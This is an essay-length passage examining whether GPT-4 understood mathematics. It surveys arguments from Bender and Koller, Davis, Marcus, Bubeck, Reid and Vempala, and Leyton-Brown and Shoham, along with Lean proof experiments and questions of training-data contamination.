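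Yousefzadeh and Cao's other results count more clearly against GPT-4. They broke their proof into 61 smaller statements and asked GPT-4 to prove them in ordinary language and in Lean. None of the ordinary-language proofs was correct, and only about 1% of the Lean proofs were, even after ten rounds of feedback. Unfamiliar notation is unlikely to explain all of this, because they checked that GPT-4 could restate the problems in English. But they had removed every statement that Lean's automatic tools could prove, so the test left out the easiest parts. Still, if GPT-4 had understood the argument well, it should have proved at least a few of the statements in ordinary language.

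None of this settles whether GPT-4 knew why its disputed line was true. Readers who supply the missing inequality see a competent proof with a step left out, but others may see a bluff. The network calculates before it prints each token, so one reader went too far in arguing against filling the gap on the grounds that a language model does no reasoning beyond what it prints. GPT-4 might have used the inequality without writing it down, but we can't determine that from the printed proof.

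A follow-up question would have been more informative. The team could have asked why the sum would exceed 2*xy*, or replaced 2*xy* in the problem with *x* + *y*. After that change, the first half of the proof still works and shows that *g*(*x*) ≤ *x* for every *x*. Someone who had only learned the shape of the argument would probably then answer *g*(*x*) = *x*. But that inequality implies that *g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) ≤ *x* + *y* for every pair, so every number is a partner of every other, and no function satisfies the condition.

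## The case that GPT-4 only imitated mathematics

Critics of "Sparks of AGI" often claimed both that GPT-4 did not understand mathematics and that nobody had shown that it did. The first claim needs an argument that rules understanding out. The second is about the evidence, and it could be true even if GPT-4 understood everything it wrote.

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, made both claims when she debated Bubeck in California in March 2025. According to *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), an account by the Computer History Museum, which hosted the debate, Bender argued that language models do not understand. She added that anyone who says they do is making an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence, including training data that others can inspect. Bender, who helped coin the term "stochastic parrot", had worked out her main argument for the first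 claim before GPT-4 existed.

### Form and meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding an expression is working out *i* from *e*. Someone who hears "Open the window!" understands it if they can tell what the speaker wants.

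Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model learns from form alone, because its only training task is to predict text.
2. Meaning connects form to something outside language.
3. Form alone, in any quantity, does not carry enough information for a learner to recover that connection.
4. So a language model does not learn meaning, and cannot understand what it reads or writes.

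Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about two English speakers on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, although it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply followed similar messages in the past. When she asks how to use some sticks to fight off a bear, it can't give a useful answer.

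The islander accepts the octopus's reply about the catapult because she assumes that whoever sent it meant something. Bender made the same point about chatbots in 2025, saying that their answers make sense because we make sense of them. A reader who fills a gap in GPT-4's olympiad proof may likewise be crediting the model with understanding that the reader supplied.

The first premise does not quite fit the public version of GPT-4. OpenAI had fine-tuned that version with human feedback, and Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn some meaning from data that goes beyond form. But this doesn't help Bubeck much, because his team worked with a version from before the fine-tuning.

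The third premise is harder to defend. Bender and Koller point out that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a network that doesn't know what words refer to might still learn a rule from examples instead of memorising replies. A child who has learned to add in columns can add any two whole numbers without having memorised the answers.

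### Three plus five

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on arithmetic. They gave it the words "Three plus five equals" and generated five continuations. Four gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other continued into a story without giving a number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and argued that it was beyond any pure language model.

That prediction failed the same year. The computer scientist Ernest Davis reports in *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence* that GPT-3, released in 2020, got every two-digit addition right when the prompt included a few correct examples. But its accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, and it solved only 21.3% of problems with two operations on single digits, such as (2 + 4) × 6.

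If GPT-3 produced correct sums without knowing what they meant, as a defender of Bender and Koller could say, then GPT-2's wrong sums were no evidence of missing meaning either. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that the argument from form alone predicts nothing about tasks that take place entirely in language. Bender and Koller did expect failures in such tasks, since the octopus in their thought experiment fails while communicating only by telegraph. Without those predictions, no performance could refute the argument, not even the proof of a new theorem, and only a dispute about how to define meaning remains.

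Another of their examples is closer to mathematics. They imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without showing it what any program does when it runs. They take a program's meaning to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, so a model that had learned the meaning of Java could execute a program. They think this model could not. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state the output a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could conceivably pick up the meaning of Java from these tests if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

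This is a large concession for arithmetic, because mathematical writing is full of such tests. The line "3 × 7 = 21" gives two inputs and an output. If the meaning of "×" is the function from pairs of numbers to their products, then the training text contains many examples of that function. Nobody designed GPT-4 to recognise these as tests, but that may not matter, because predicting "21" after "3 × 7 =" already means giving the output for an input.

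### The brain in the vat

Ma and colleagues start from a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A computer feeds signals to a brain in a vat, giving the person the experience of an ordinary life. The person can talk fluently about trees, but the word "tree" has no connection with any real tree. Ma and colleagues think language models are in the same position because their symbols lead only to other symbols, as when someone who knows no Chinese looks up a word in a Chinese dictionary and finds it defined in Chinese.

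They tried to show this by having two sessions of GPT-4 talk to each other, starting from the remark "It is hot today". Within a few turns the sessions were only exchanging thanks and good wishes. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single conversation between two copies of a system that OpenAI had trained to be polite, and neither copy had information that the other lacked.

They hold that knowing and acting are inseparable. A baby learns what a cup is by drinking from it, feeling its weight and finding out that a cup without a handle is still a cup. By this standard, a model can't understand through reading alone and has to try things and learn from the results.

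For mathematics, Ma and colleagues relied on exam scores. On questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, GPT-4 scored 93.8% in English, where the average candidate scored 69%. On the fill-in mathematics questions it scored 11%, against 73% for the average candidate. It scored 23% in the mathematics part of an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, where guessing would have given about 10%. Ma and colleagues took this pattern as a sign of cramming, because GPT-4 did best in subjects where memorising helps. GPT-4 did badly on the mathematics questions, but we can't tell from the scores how it got its correct answers. It could have understood the few problems it solved, as a weak student can.

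Tests of logical deduction in their survey gave a more telling result. Researchers replaced the ordinary words in each problem with arbitrary symbols but kept the logic the same. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 68.8%, where guessing would score about 50%. (Ma and colleagues call the result close to random, but that description fits the older ChatGPT, which scored 52.6%, much better than it fits GPT-4.) The drop suggests that GPT-4 relied partly on familiar words. But people also find an argument easier to follow when it is about dogs and bears than when it is about symbols such as e4 and e5.

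### Whether numbers need a world

An octopus could never see the things that words like "coconut" refer to, but it is less obvious what it would have to see to understand "prime". In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) imagines a being that has never had any senses. He finds it conceivable that such a being could judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. If so, thinking about arithmetic does not require senses, although he is less sure about geometry, which may depend on a sense of space. He notes that psychologists have good evidence of a sensory element in concepts such as "red", but much less for "two".

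Chalmers argues that a thinker without senses is possible, but he does not conclude that language models think. GPT-4 might lack both senses and thought. His argument is more effective against Ma and colleagues than against Bender and Koller, who require a link to something outside language but not necessarily through the senses. They accept that speakers can talk about abstract worlds such as bank accounts, and they describe arithmetic as an external world too.

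Formalists deny that mathematics needs such a world at all. They see it as the manipulation of symbols according to rules. Addition, for example, follows from two rules, where S*x* is the symbol that comes after *x*:

*x* + 0 = *x*
*x* + S*y* = S(*x* + *y*)

The second rule turns SS0 + S0 into S(SS0 + 0), and the first turns that into SSS0. These steps show that 2 + 1 = 3, but someone could carry them out without knowing that the symbols stood for numbers. In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) uses this view to defend language models. He grants that simple counting may depend on childhood experience, but says that even for most professional mathematicians, the meaning of an axiom is its role in the formal system. If he is right, GPT-4 had access to everything that matters, because the rules and a vast number of examples of their use are in text.

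The usual answer is that rules don't explain why anyone uses them. The rule *x* + S*y* = S(*x* + *y*) is useful because putting three eggs next to two eggs gives five eggs. On a clock, five hours after nine is two, so people use different rules for hours. A formalist can describe both systems but has no reason to prefer either for a given job. *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, who objected that strict formalism "can't explain which of many formulas matter". Meaning also helps mathematicians guess what is true and how to prove it. For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 is 16, or 4 × 4, and a diagram shows why. Three dots placed around two sides of a single dot make a two-by-two square, five more make a three-by-three square, and seven more make a four-by-four square. Each odd number is the next L-shaped border, so the total is always a square.

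This is a good account of how people come to understand numbers, but it doesn't show that nothing else could. The last paragraph described the diagram in words, and a reader can check it without any dots.

Some mathematics also has no physical subject matter. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) gives the example of George Boole, who turned the everyday reasoning behind "and", "or" and "not" into algebra. Written arguments record this human practice, so a model that learns only from text has less to miss here than it does with coconuts.

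### Word problems and a false proof

The objection is stronger when people apply mathematics to physical objects. Davis gives this problem: a cylindrical container 8 cm across contains 200 cubic centimetres of water, and someone places a solid 4 cm cube of rock on the bottom. How high is the water?

The base has an area of about 50.3 cm². If the water covers the rock, the two together fill 264 cm³, so the water is about 5.25 cm deep. That is above the top of the rock, so the water does cover it. With only 100 cm³ of water, the same calculation gives 3.26 cm, which is below the top of the rock. The rock must then stick out, so the water fills only the space around it and is about 2.9 cm deep. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the right calculation takes some knowledge of how rocks and water behave.

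Davis wrote that no AI system in 2023 could solve such problems reliably. He also described how a system can score well without this knowledge. One model, trained on a collection of school problems, seems to have learned to multiply when it saw the word "every" and divide when it saw "each". It could work out how many letters John delivered if he left 3 at every one of 8 houses. But if John left 3 letters at every house and delivered 24 in all, it got the number of houses wrong. This is a clear case of imitation, although the model was not GPT-4.

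Davis tested GPT-4 through Microsoft's Bing chatbot in May 2023. He described four children's marbles and asked for the total. GPT-4 answered 11, then correctly listed the children's shares as 5, 2, 3 and 2, which add up to 12. It gave the total before listing the shares, so the error may reflect the order in which it worked more than a failure to understand counting.

A proof that Davis got from the same chatbot is more damaging. He asked for a proof of Fermat's little theorem, which states that if *p* is prime and *a* is not a multiple of *p*, then *a*ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For instance, 2⁴ is 16, which is one more than a multiple of 5. A standard proof shows first that *a*ᵖ and *a* leave the same remainder, by going from each number *k* to the next. When *p* is 5, the expansion is

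(*k* + 1)⁵ = *k*⁵ + 5*k*⁴ + 10*k*³ + 10*k*² + 5*k* + 1.

The four middle terms are multiples of 5, so they don't affect the remainder, which leaves *k*⁵ + 1. If *k*⁵ has the same remainder as *k*, then *k*⁵ + 1 has the same remainder as *k* + 1, as required.

GPT-4 used the power *p* − 1 instead. For *p* = 5, that gives

(*k* + 1)⁴ = *k*⁴ + 4*k*³ + 6*k*² + 4*k* + 1,

and the middle coefficients are not multiples of 5. GPT-4 dropped the middle terms anyway, on the grounds that *p* − 1 is divisible by *p*, which is never true. It was left with 1 + 1, announced that the remainder is always 2, and declared that this proved a theorem in which the remainder is 1.

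Davis calls this a misremembering of the correct proof. He thinks GPT-4 would have rejected each of the false statements on its own, but accepted them here because they let it finish an argument that looked like the ones it had seen. That is hard to reconcile with understanding this proof, but it doesn't show what GPT-4 was doing when it got a proof right. Davis also notes that its attempt at a different proof of the same theorem was flawed but on the right track.

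Davis doubts that weaknesses like these will stop AI from constructing formal proofs in pure mathematics. He points out that the best chess programs play very well but cannot name a fork or discuss an article about chess. He expects common sense to matter more in applied mathematics and, with less confidence, in reading proofs written by people.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus focused on the second claim, that nobody had shown that GPT-4 understood. OpenAI had declined to describe the model's size, architecture, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. In his March 2023 blog post *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*, Marcus called the model amazing but complained that without these details nobody could explain its successes or predict its failures.

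After "Sparks of AGI" appeared, Marcus argued in another post that other scientists could not test its main claim without access to the training data. Davis had also told him that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to that data. A question that was new when a researcher typed it in might therefore not be new to the next version of the model.

Marcus also thought the claim too vague to test. He asked whether a calculator might count as an early and incomplete version of AGI.

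His objection weakens the evidence in "Sparks of AGI", but he went too far in writing that the claim "literally cannot be tested with serious scrutiny". A researcher can write a new question and use it once, and others have since tested models on unpublished proofs. But outsiders could not check how closely a new question resembled something in GPT-4's training data. This limitation matters a great deal for a rhyming version of Euclid's proof, and less for Li's question about whether Chebyshev's inequality holds for √2 − 2.

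The secrecy about GPT-4's training data was a problem for the critics too, because without the data nobody could show that GPT-4 had copied a particular proof. Marcus's argument therefore supports withholding judgment. Concluding that GPT-4 did not understand mathematics requires further support, such as Bender's argument or Davis's examples.

The critics also disagreed about what GPT-4 was missing, so different evidence would have answered each of them.

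| Critic | Criterion | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Connecting expressions with what speakers use them to communicate | Training on more than the form of language |
| Ma and colleagues | Forming concepts by acting on things | Learning something new by trial and error |
| Davis | Seeing how a problem's meaning determines the mathematics | Reliable answers to simple problems about everyday things |
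| Marcus | Success on problems that outsiders can confirm are new | Open training data |

### Bubeck's reply in 2025

At the museum debate, Bubeck agreed with Bender that benchmarks do not show understanding, but he still wanted to question a system and see how deep it could go. Bender thought that giving a system text and reading the text it returned would only test how closely it modelled its training data, even if the output looked like reasoning.

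Bubeck's main reply was that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder". If the verdict depends on who is looking, Bender's is as good as his, so the reply can't show that she was wrong. He also retreated from his 2023 claim that the unicorn's horn was undeniable evidence of reasoning.

He then suggested asking whether a chatbot has helped people to understand more, instead of whether it understands. This question is easier to answer, but a good textbook also helps people to understand mathematics, and nobody thinks the textbook understands it. Bender could accept every such success and still say that only the reader understood. Bubeck came close to saying this himself when he called understanding a human journey and predicted that people would not accept a mathematical breakthrough by a language model until they could fully understand it.

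Neither reply addresses Bender's demand for open data. Bubeck also argued that understanding is a continuum, and that language models are both parrot and spark, in a shifting balance. This challenges an assumption behind much of the criticism, because a system that gets Fermat's little theorem wrong might still understand why √2 − 2 is not an allowed value of *k*.

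## The views that understanding comes in degrees or in different kinds

Bubeck's idea of a continuum matches how people already talk about one another's understanding. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around it. In a classroom we might say that the child understands why the Earth orbits the Sun. We would not say so in a university astrophysics seminar, where the standard is higher, and a student who does well there may fall short among experts. Wei notes that philosophers widely accept degrees of understanding, though not usually of knowledge.

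If understanding comes in degrees, whether GPT-4 understood mathematics depends on the standard used, just as whether someone is tall does. On this view, people and machines have the same kind of understanding in different amounts, which some researchers doubt.

### Different modes of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer surveyed the dispute shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. Until a few years earlier, they write, AI researchers had generally agreed that no machine understood its data as people do. A face-recognition program, for instance, does not understand that faces are parts of bodies. Language models ended this agreement. One camp held that the models already understood language to some extent, and some researchers expected larger networks with more data to reach human-level understanding. The other camp held that the models had learned the form of language without its meaning, and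 one scholar thought they were more like libraries than thinkers.

The first camp relied partly on benchmark scores, and Mitchell and Krakauer give an example of how these can mislead. BERT, an earlier language model, came close to human performance on a test of choosing which of two statements was consistent with an argument. Other researchers then found that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the answer. When they altered the questions to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing. A person with BERT's original score would almost certainly have understood the arguments, so the example supports Bubeck's objection to tests designed for people.

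Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as based on compact models of causes. Ptolemy accounted for the motions of the planets with circles upon circles, Kepler with ellipses, and Newton with gravity. A language model instead relies on a vast number of statistical correlations. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that these correlations, if they work well enough, might count as a new mode of understanding, one of several "species in a larger zoo of related concepts". They expect the statistical mode to do better where there is a lot of recorded knowledge and performance matters most, and the human mode to do better where knowledge is limited and causes are clear. Mathematics fits neither case neatly, because its literature is enormous but a good proof can be very short.

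The phrase "a different mode of understanding" could become a euphemism for failure. BERT's trick with the word "not" differed from what people do, but it stopped working as soon as the questions changed. The phrase is informative only if the machine's mode keeps working on new problems.

Mitchell still held a similar view in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026). When asked what would count as evidence that an AI system understands, she said she was not sure there was "any sort of single notion of real understanding", and mentioned a philosopher who had divided understanding into 25 types. She now speaks of dimensions of understanding. A chatbot may write a coherent short story and then give strange answers to questions about it, so it understands along one dimension but not another. She suggested that deep understanding might mean understanding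 along many dimensions.

### Five levels of understanding an algorithm

Reid and Vempala (2024), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, proposed a scale of understanding for algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures such as long division. They chose algorithms partly because code and examples can represent them completely, so the objection that a model is trained only on linguistic form is weaker for algorithms than for physical objects such as coconuts.

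One of their two test cases is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. We divide the larger number by the smaller, then repeat with the smaller number and the remainder. For 24 and 15, this gives

24 = 1 × 15 + 9
15 = 1 × 9 + 6
9 = 1 × 6 + 3
6 = 2 × 3 + 0

The answer is 3, the last remainder before 0. The method works because any number that divides both 24 and 15 also divides 24 − 15, and any number that divides both 15 and 9 also divides 15 + 9. Each pair therefore has the same common divisors as the pair before it.

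| Level | What the person or system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get the right answer in simple cases | Find the greatest common divisor of 24 and 15 |
| 2 | Show each step | Do the same for 462 and 948, with working |
| 3 | Give instructions that work for any input | Write a program for the method |
| 4 | Find an input with a given property, or explain the method to a particular audience | Find the number below 55 that takes the most steps when paired with 55 |
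| 5 | Work out what happens if the input or the algorithm changes | Decide whether doubling the larger number always adds steps |

Reid and Vempala point out that a fixed script could pass the first three levels. Level 4 takes more insight. The answer to the example is 34, because dividing 55 by 34 leaves 21, and the following remainders are 13, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0. These numbers belong to the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Until the last division, the smaller number goes into the larger only once, so the numbers shrink as slowly as possible. Someone who sees this does not have to try all 54 candidates.

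The answer to the level 5 example is no, because Euclid's method takes two divisions for 3 and 2 but only one for 6 and 2. Another question of the same sort is what happens to Euclid's proof about primes if we add 2 to the product instead of 1.

### GPT-4 and the students

Reid and Vempala gave 34 computer science students a question for each level, on either Euclid's method or the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm, which calculates how much can flow through a network whose links have limited capacity. They excluded students who said they did not understand the algorithm or who answered fewer than half the questions, which left 13 undergraduates and 10 doctoral students. Average scores fell from each question to the next, and the doctoral students did better than the undergraduates on the last two. The scale therefore seems to measure something like depth of understanding in people.

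GPT-4 and the later GPT-4o did about equally well, and both beat GPT-3.5 on every question. GPT-4 scored close to the doctoral students, who were clearly better only at level 5. The GPT models on average beat the undergraduates at levels 3, 4 and 5.

Reid and Vempala warn against concluding that GPT-4 understood these algorithms better than an undergraduate does, because they tested few students and some may have been tired. GPT-4 had probably also been trained on many explanations of both algorithms. They reply that their calculation questions used random numbers, so the exact questions were almost certainly new, and that students have read explanations too. The first reply is convincing for the calculations, but less so for a question about why Fibonacci numbers take the most steps, which textbooks discuss.

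The mistakes are more informative than the averages. Students were better at carrying out an algorithm than at writing code for it, while the GPT models were better at writing the code. Reid and Vempala define level 3 to include levels 1 and 2, so a system that writes a perfect program but makes mistakes in the calculations has not properly reached level 3. Wei's theory also assumes that anyone who meets a higher standard meets the lower ones. GPT-4's abilities did not follow this order, so a single level would misdescribe it.

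Some mistakes were unlike anything the students did. Reid and Vempala asked whether the greatest common divisor (gcd) of *a*, *b* and *c* equals gcd(gcd(*a*, *b*), gcd(*b*, *c*)). The two are always equal, but GPT-3.5 gave 8, 12 and 6 as a counterexample, for which both are 2. GPT-4 detected when its counterexamples failed but kept proposing new ones, and some of its answers ended in nonsense.

Another question asked for a network in which the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm would send flow along exactly six routes. The easy answer is to put six separate routes side by side. Six of the nine students who were given this question described such a network, and the other three did not attempt it. None of the networks the GPT models proposed needed six routes. Reid and Vempala still credit GPT-4 with a "functional understanding" of both algorithms, but say this understanding was not fully robust.

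### A passing grade over a range of questions

Leyton-Brown and Shoham keep the yes-or-no answer but give it separately for each subject. They observe that people always understand something in particular, such as arithmetic, magnetism or Buddhism. They define a subject as a set of questions, the probability of asking each one, and a rule that scores every answer from 0 ("ridiculous") to 1. Their suggested thresholds, an average score of 0.7 and one ridiculous answer in a thousand, apply to each subject as a whole.

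"I don't know" is a permitted answer. It would score very low for 1 + 1, but it may be the best possible answer to an unsolved question.

Suppose a system averages 0.95 on differentiation and 0.55 on arithmetic, and gives 15 ridiculous answers in every 10,000 arithmetic questions but none in differentiation. (The figures are invented, though Gowers found GPT-4 uneven in this direction.) The verdict depends on how the subject divides between the two:

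| Share of arithmetic | Average score | Ridiculous answers per 10,000 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 7.5 | understands |
| 80% | 0.63 | 12 | does not understand |

Nothing about the system has changed between the two rows.

Nobody can ask every question in the chosen set, so Leyton-Brown and Shoham work out how much a random sample shows. If a system averages 0.9 on 100 questions, we can be 95% confident that its true average is above 0.81. Ridiculous answers are harder to rule out, because a system that gives them to one in 333 questions still has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 questions without giving any. They therefore recommend asking about 10,000 questions, far more than anyone asked in any conversation with GPT-4. Paying people $10 to mark each answer would cost around $100,000.

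Explanations could reduce the amount of testing needed. If a system states its procedure for multiplication and really uses it, an examiner who checks the procedure has checked every multiplication it covers. But an explanation can be as bad as the answer. In November 2023 Leyton-Brown and Shoham told ChatGPT that event B happened during A, and that C started after A did and ended before B did. They asked whether B or C started first. Either could have started first. If A lasts from one o'clock to ten and B from four to eight, C might last from two to five or from five to seven. ChatGPT explained that A started first, then concluded that the order was B, C, A.

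### Who chooses the questions

Asking a wider range of questions can change how systems rank. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) used puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. They added five tests of the same rule: writing it as a program, telling valid examples from invalid ones, making up an example, repairing a faulty one, and working backwards from the result. Five leading models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the usual form. The models passed all five new tests on 21% to 58% of the puzzles, and the model with the lowest score in the usual form was no longer last.

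Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that passes each test 90% of the time, independently of the others, will pass all five only 59% of the time. That alone would not change the models' ranking, though. The results also varied between runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 of the 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in the next, but only 146 puzzles were passed both times.

None of the scales can determine which questions belong in the test. Wei says that the theory represents standards someone has already fixed and does not choose them. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also take the set of questions as given. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes the related argument that general intelligence cannot be reduced to a single quantity without arbitrary choices.

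Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a doctor who wants to know how well a model has done on cases like the one in front of her. Which cases are alike depends on the disease, which she is asking the model to identify. An examiner testing a model on variations of a mathematical proof has the same difficulty. Changing the power from *p* to *p* − 1 looks like a trivial variation in a proof of Fermat's little theorem, but the usual argument works for one power and fails for the other. The examiner has to understand the proof to know which variations are fair.

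This is a serious limitation, but teachers accept it whenever they write a syllabus. Two people who disagree about GPT-4 could at least publish their lists of questions and see where they differ. They have no similar way to locate their disagreement when they argue about whether the model "really" understands.

### Whether this only renames performance

Critics can object that all these scores measure performance, and that calling it understanding is just relabeling. Leyton-Brown and Shoham agree but see no problem with that. They follow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing consists entirely of its practical effects. If a system's answers are everything we would expect from understanding, they think there is nothing more to find out about whether it understands.

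Even a set of scores can overstate a model's understanding. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models to state the rule behind each puzzle in a simpler set of grid puzzles. In one puzzle, the rule was to pick the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the rarest colours, sorted their code numbers and took the second, which happened to give the right answer. Scores can also be too low. When the puzzles came as images, OpenAI's o3 solved only about 6% of them without extra tools, against 77% as text, yet a substantial share of the rules the models stated for the images were correct.

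Leyton-Brown and Shoham could answer that Claude's odd rule would fail on a longer row of colours, so the remedy is to ask more questions. This answer works for that example but not for the falling-object table, which holds an answer to every question in the set.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, avoid the objection by defining each kind of understanding in terms of what happens inside the network. A model has conceptual understanding if it forms a unified representation of different descriptions of the same thing, and "state-of-the-world" understanding if it connects such representations into facts and tracks changes. It has principled understanding if it replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them.

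Their main example of the last kind is a small network that other researchers trained on addition modulo 113, where numbers start again from 0 after 112. So 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new sums. After much more training, it got almost all the new sums right. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles on circles and add the angles, much as the hours go round on a clock. Their evidence therefore includes the network's method as well as its score. But a clock also adds hours correctly, and few people would say that it understands them. No one outside OpenAI has been able to inspect GPT-4 in this way.

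In their later paper, Queloz and Beckmann argue that large models contain many such mechanisms side by side, some sound and some crude, and that a good answer may come from any mixture of them. That would fit a system that handled the condition in Chebyshev's inequality correctly and then got Fermat's little theorem wrong. Their argument also weakens Bubeck's use of follow-up questions. A teacher who hears a pupil explain a proof well can usually presume that the pupil will also spot a missing step. If Queloz and Beckmann are right, an examiner can't presume this of a language model and has to test each ability separately.

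## Whether the model had already seen the answers

Many people counted a correct answer from GPT-4 as evidence of understanding only if the model could not have copied it. Similarly, a teacher who sets a question from last year's exam learns little from a perfect answer, because the pupil may have memorised the published solution. A model that copied an answer may still understand it, since most people who understand Euclid's proof read it somewhere first.

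To apply the criterion, we need to know what GPT-4 trained on, which OpenAI kept secret. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2023), in *Large Language Models' Understanding of Math*, tried to infer it from disclosures about other models. GPT-f, an earlier model for proving theorems, had trained on public code, research papers, a mathematics question-and-answer site and a vast collection of web pages. They therefore assumed that GPT-4 might have seen any formal proof on the web. Even a proof that is not on the web could have reached GPT-4 if OpenAI hired experts to write it or if a user typed it in.

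Judging by the dates, GPT-4 had probably not seen a solution to the olympiad problem in "Sparks of AGI". Contestants first saw the problem in July 2022. OpenAI's technical report gives September 2021 as the end of most of the training data, though it mentions a small amount of newer text. When Yousefzadeh and Cao questioned GPT-4 in June 2023, it gave the same month as the date of its last update.

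### Easy statements in Lean

Yousefzadeh and Cao looked for easy statements whose proofs GPT-4 could not have copied. They searched Google for a formal proof of each statement and kept those without one in the results. They then gave GPT-4 the statements in Lean, so that it would not have to translate them from English, and asked for proofs. GPT-4 failed in all five cases they published.

| Statement | GPT-4's attempt |
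|---|---|
| Every natural number is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, or is greater than 6 | Split the problem into cases with a function called nat.cases_on |
| Every natural number is less than 5, equal to 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, or greater than 9 | Split it into cases and used the fact that *n* + 1 is always greater than 0 |
| No natural number *x* has *x*² = 27 | Defined *y* as √27, then tried to prove *y*² < 27 and *y* < *x* < *y* + 2 |
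| If 0 < *c* ≤ *b* ≤ *a* and 0 < *x* ≤ *y* ≤ *z*, then *x*/*c* + *y*/*a* + *z*/*b* ≤ *x*/*a* + *y*/*b* + *z*/*c* | Compared the two sides term by term, starting with *x*/*c* ≤ *x*/*a* |
| If *p* < *q* ≤ 0, then *p*² > *q*² (for two particular expressions *p* and *q*) | Squared both sides and kept the inequality pointing the same way |

The statement about 27 has a very short proof on paper. The square of 5 is 25 and the square of 6 is 36, so the squares of whole numbers up to 5 are too small and those of 6 and above are too large. When GPT-4 failed, Yousefzadeh and Cao made the problem easier by adding the condition that *x* is at least 6. GPT-4 then showed that 36 ≤ *x*², replaced *x*² with 27 to get 36 ≤ 27, and cited a library result called not_le_of_lt. Yousefzadeh and Cao judged this approach sensible but the proof wrong.

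They concluded that GPT-4 could reproduce, rephrase and polish proofs it had seen, but had not grasped even basic mathematical concepts.

### Mistakes in Lean and mistakes in mathematics

Some of their criticisms of GPT-4 are themselves mistaken. In the first case, they call nat.cases_on an "imaginary" term that GPT-4 should have defined before using it. In fact it is built into Lean. Lean defines the natural numbers by two rules: 0 is a natural number, and every natural number has a successor. For any type of object with a definition like this, Lean automatically creates a function that splits a proof into one case for each rule. In Lean 3, which GPT-4 was writing, the one for natural numbers is nat.cases_on. (Lean 4 spells it Nat.casesOn.)

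The function GPT-4 started with also suits the problem. Either *x* is 0, or it is *n* + 1 for some *n*. Splitting *n* in the same way turns the second case into 1 or *n* + 2, and after seven splits *x* is either a number from 0 to 6 or *n* + 7, which is greater than 6. GPT-4's proof may still have been wrong.

Yousefzadeh and Cao suspected that GPT-4 had borrowed from an example about the days of the week in a Lean tutorial. A search combining two phrases from the answer, "nat.cases_on" and "or.inl rfl", found only six results, all official Lean documents. But "or.inl rfl" is a standard way to prove "A or B" when A is an equation such as 0 = 0. Anyone who split this problem into cases might write both phrases, so the overlap is weak evidence of copying.

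They also misread the result that GPT-4 cited in the easier problem about 27. The result states that if *a* < *b*, then *b* ≤ *a* is false. With *a* = 27 and *b* = 36, this means 36 ≤ 27 is false, which is the contradiction the proof needs. They wrote ≥ instead of ≤ and concluded that the result could not help. GPT-4 did not produce working code, but it had found the mathematical argument.

Even its attempt at the harder version may have been on the right track. Yousefzadeh and Cao describe *y* as a natural number, and Lean's square root for natural numbers rounds down, which would make *y* equal to 5. Then *y*² < 27 is true, and 5 < *x* < 7 leaves only *x* = 6, whose square is 36.

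The last two failures are more serious, because they would be mistakes in any language. If *x* and *c* are 1 and *a* is 2, then *x*/*c* ≤ *x*/*a* says that 1 ≤ ½. A correct proof has to compare the sums as a whole. The right side minus the left side equals

(*y* − *x*)(1/*b* − 1/*a*) + (*z* − *x*)(1/*c* − 1/*b*),

and none of the four brackets can be negative. In the fifth case, GPT-4 wrote a comment explaining that squaring keeps the direction of the inequality because neither side is positive. But −3 is less than −2, while 9 is greater than 4. Yousefzadeh and Cao found no web page containing both of the library results that GPT-4 used here, and they accepted that it had come up with this wrong answer by itself. That counts against its understanding of inequalities, but it also doesn't fit the idea that GPT-4 only repeated what it had read.

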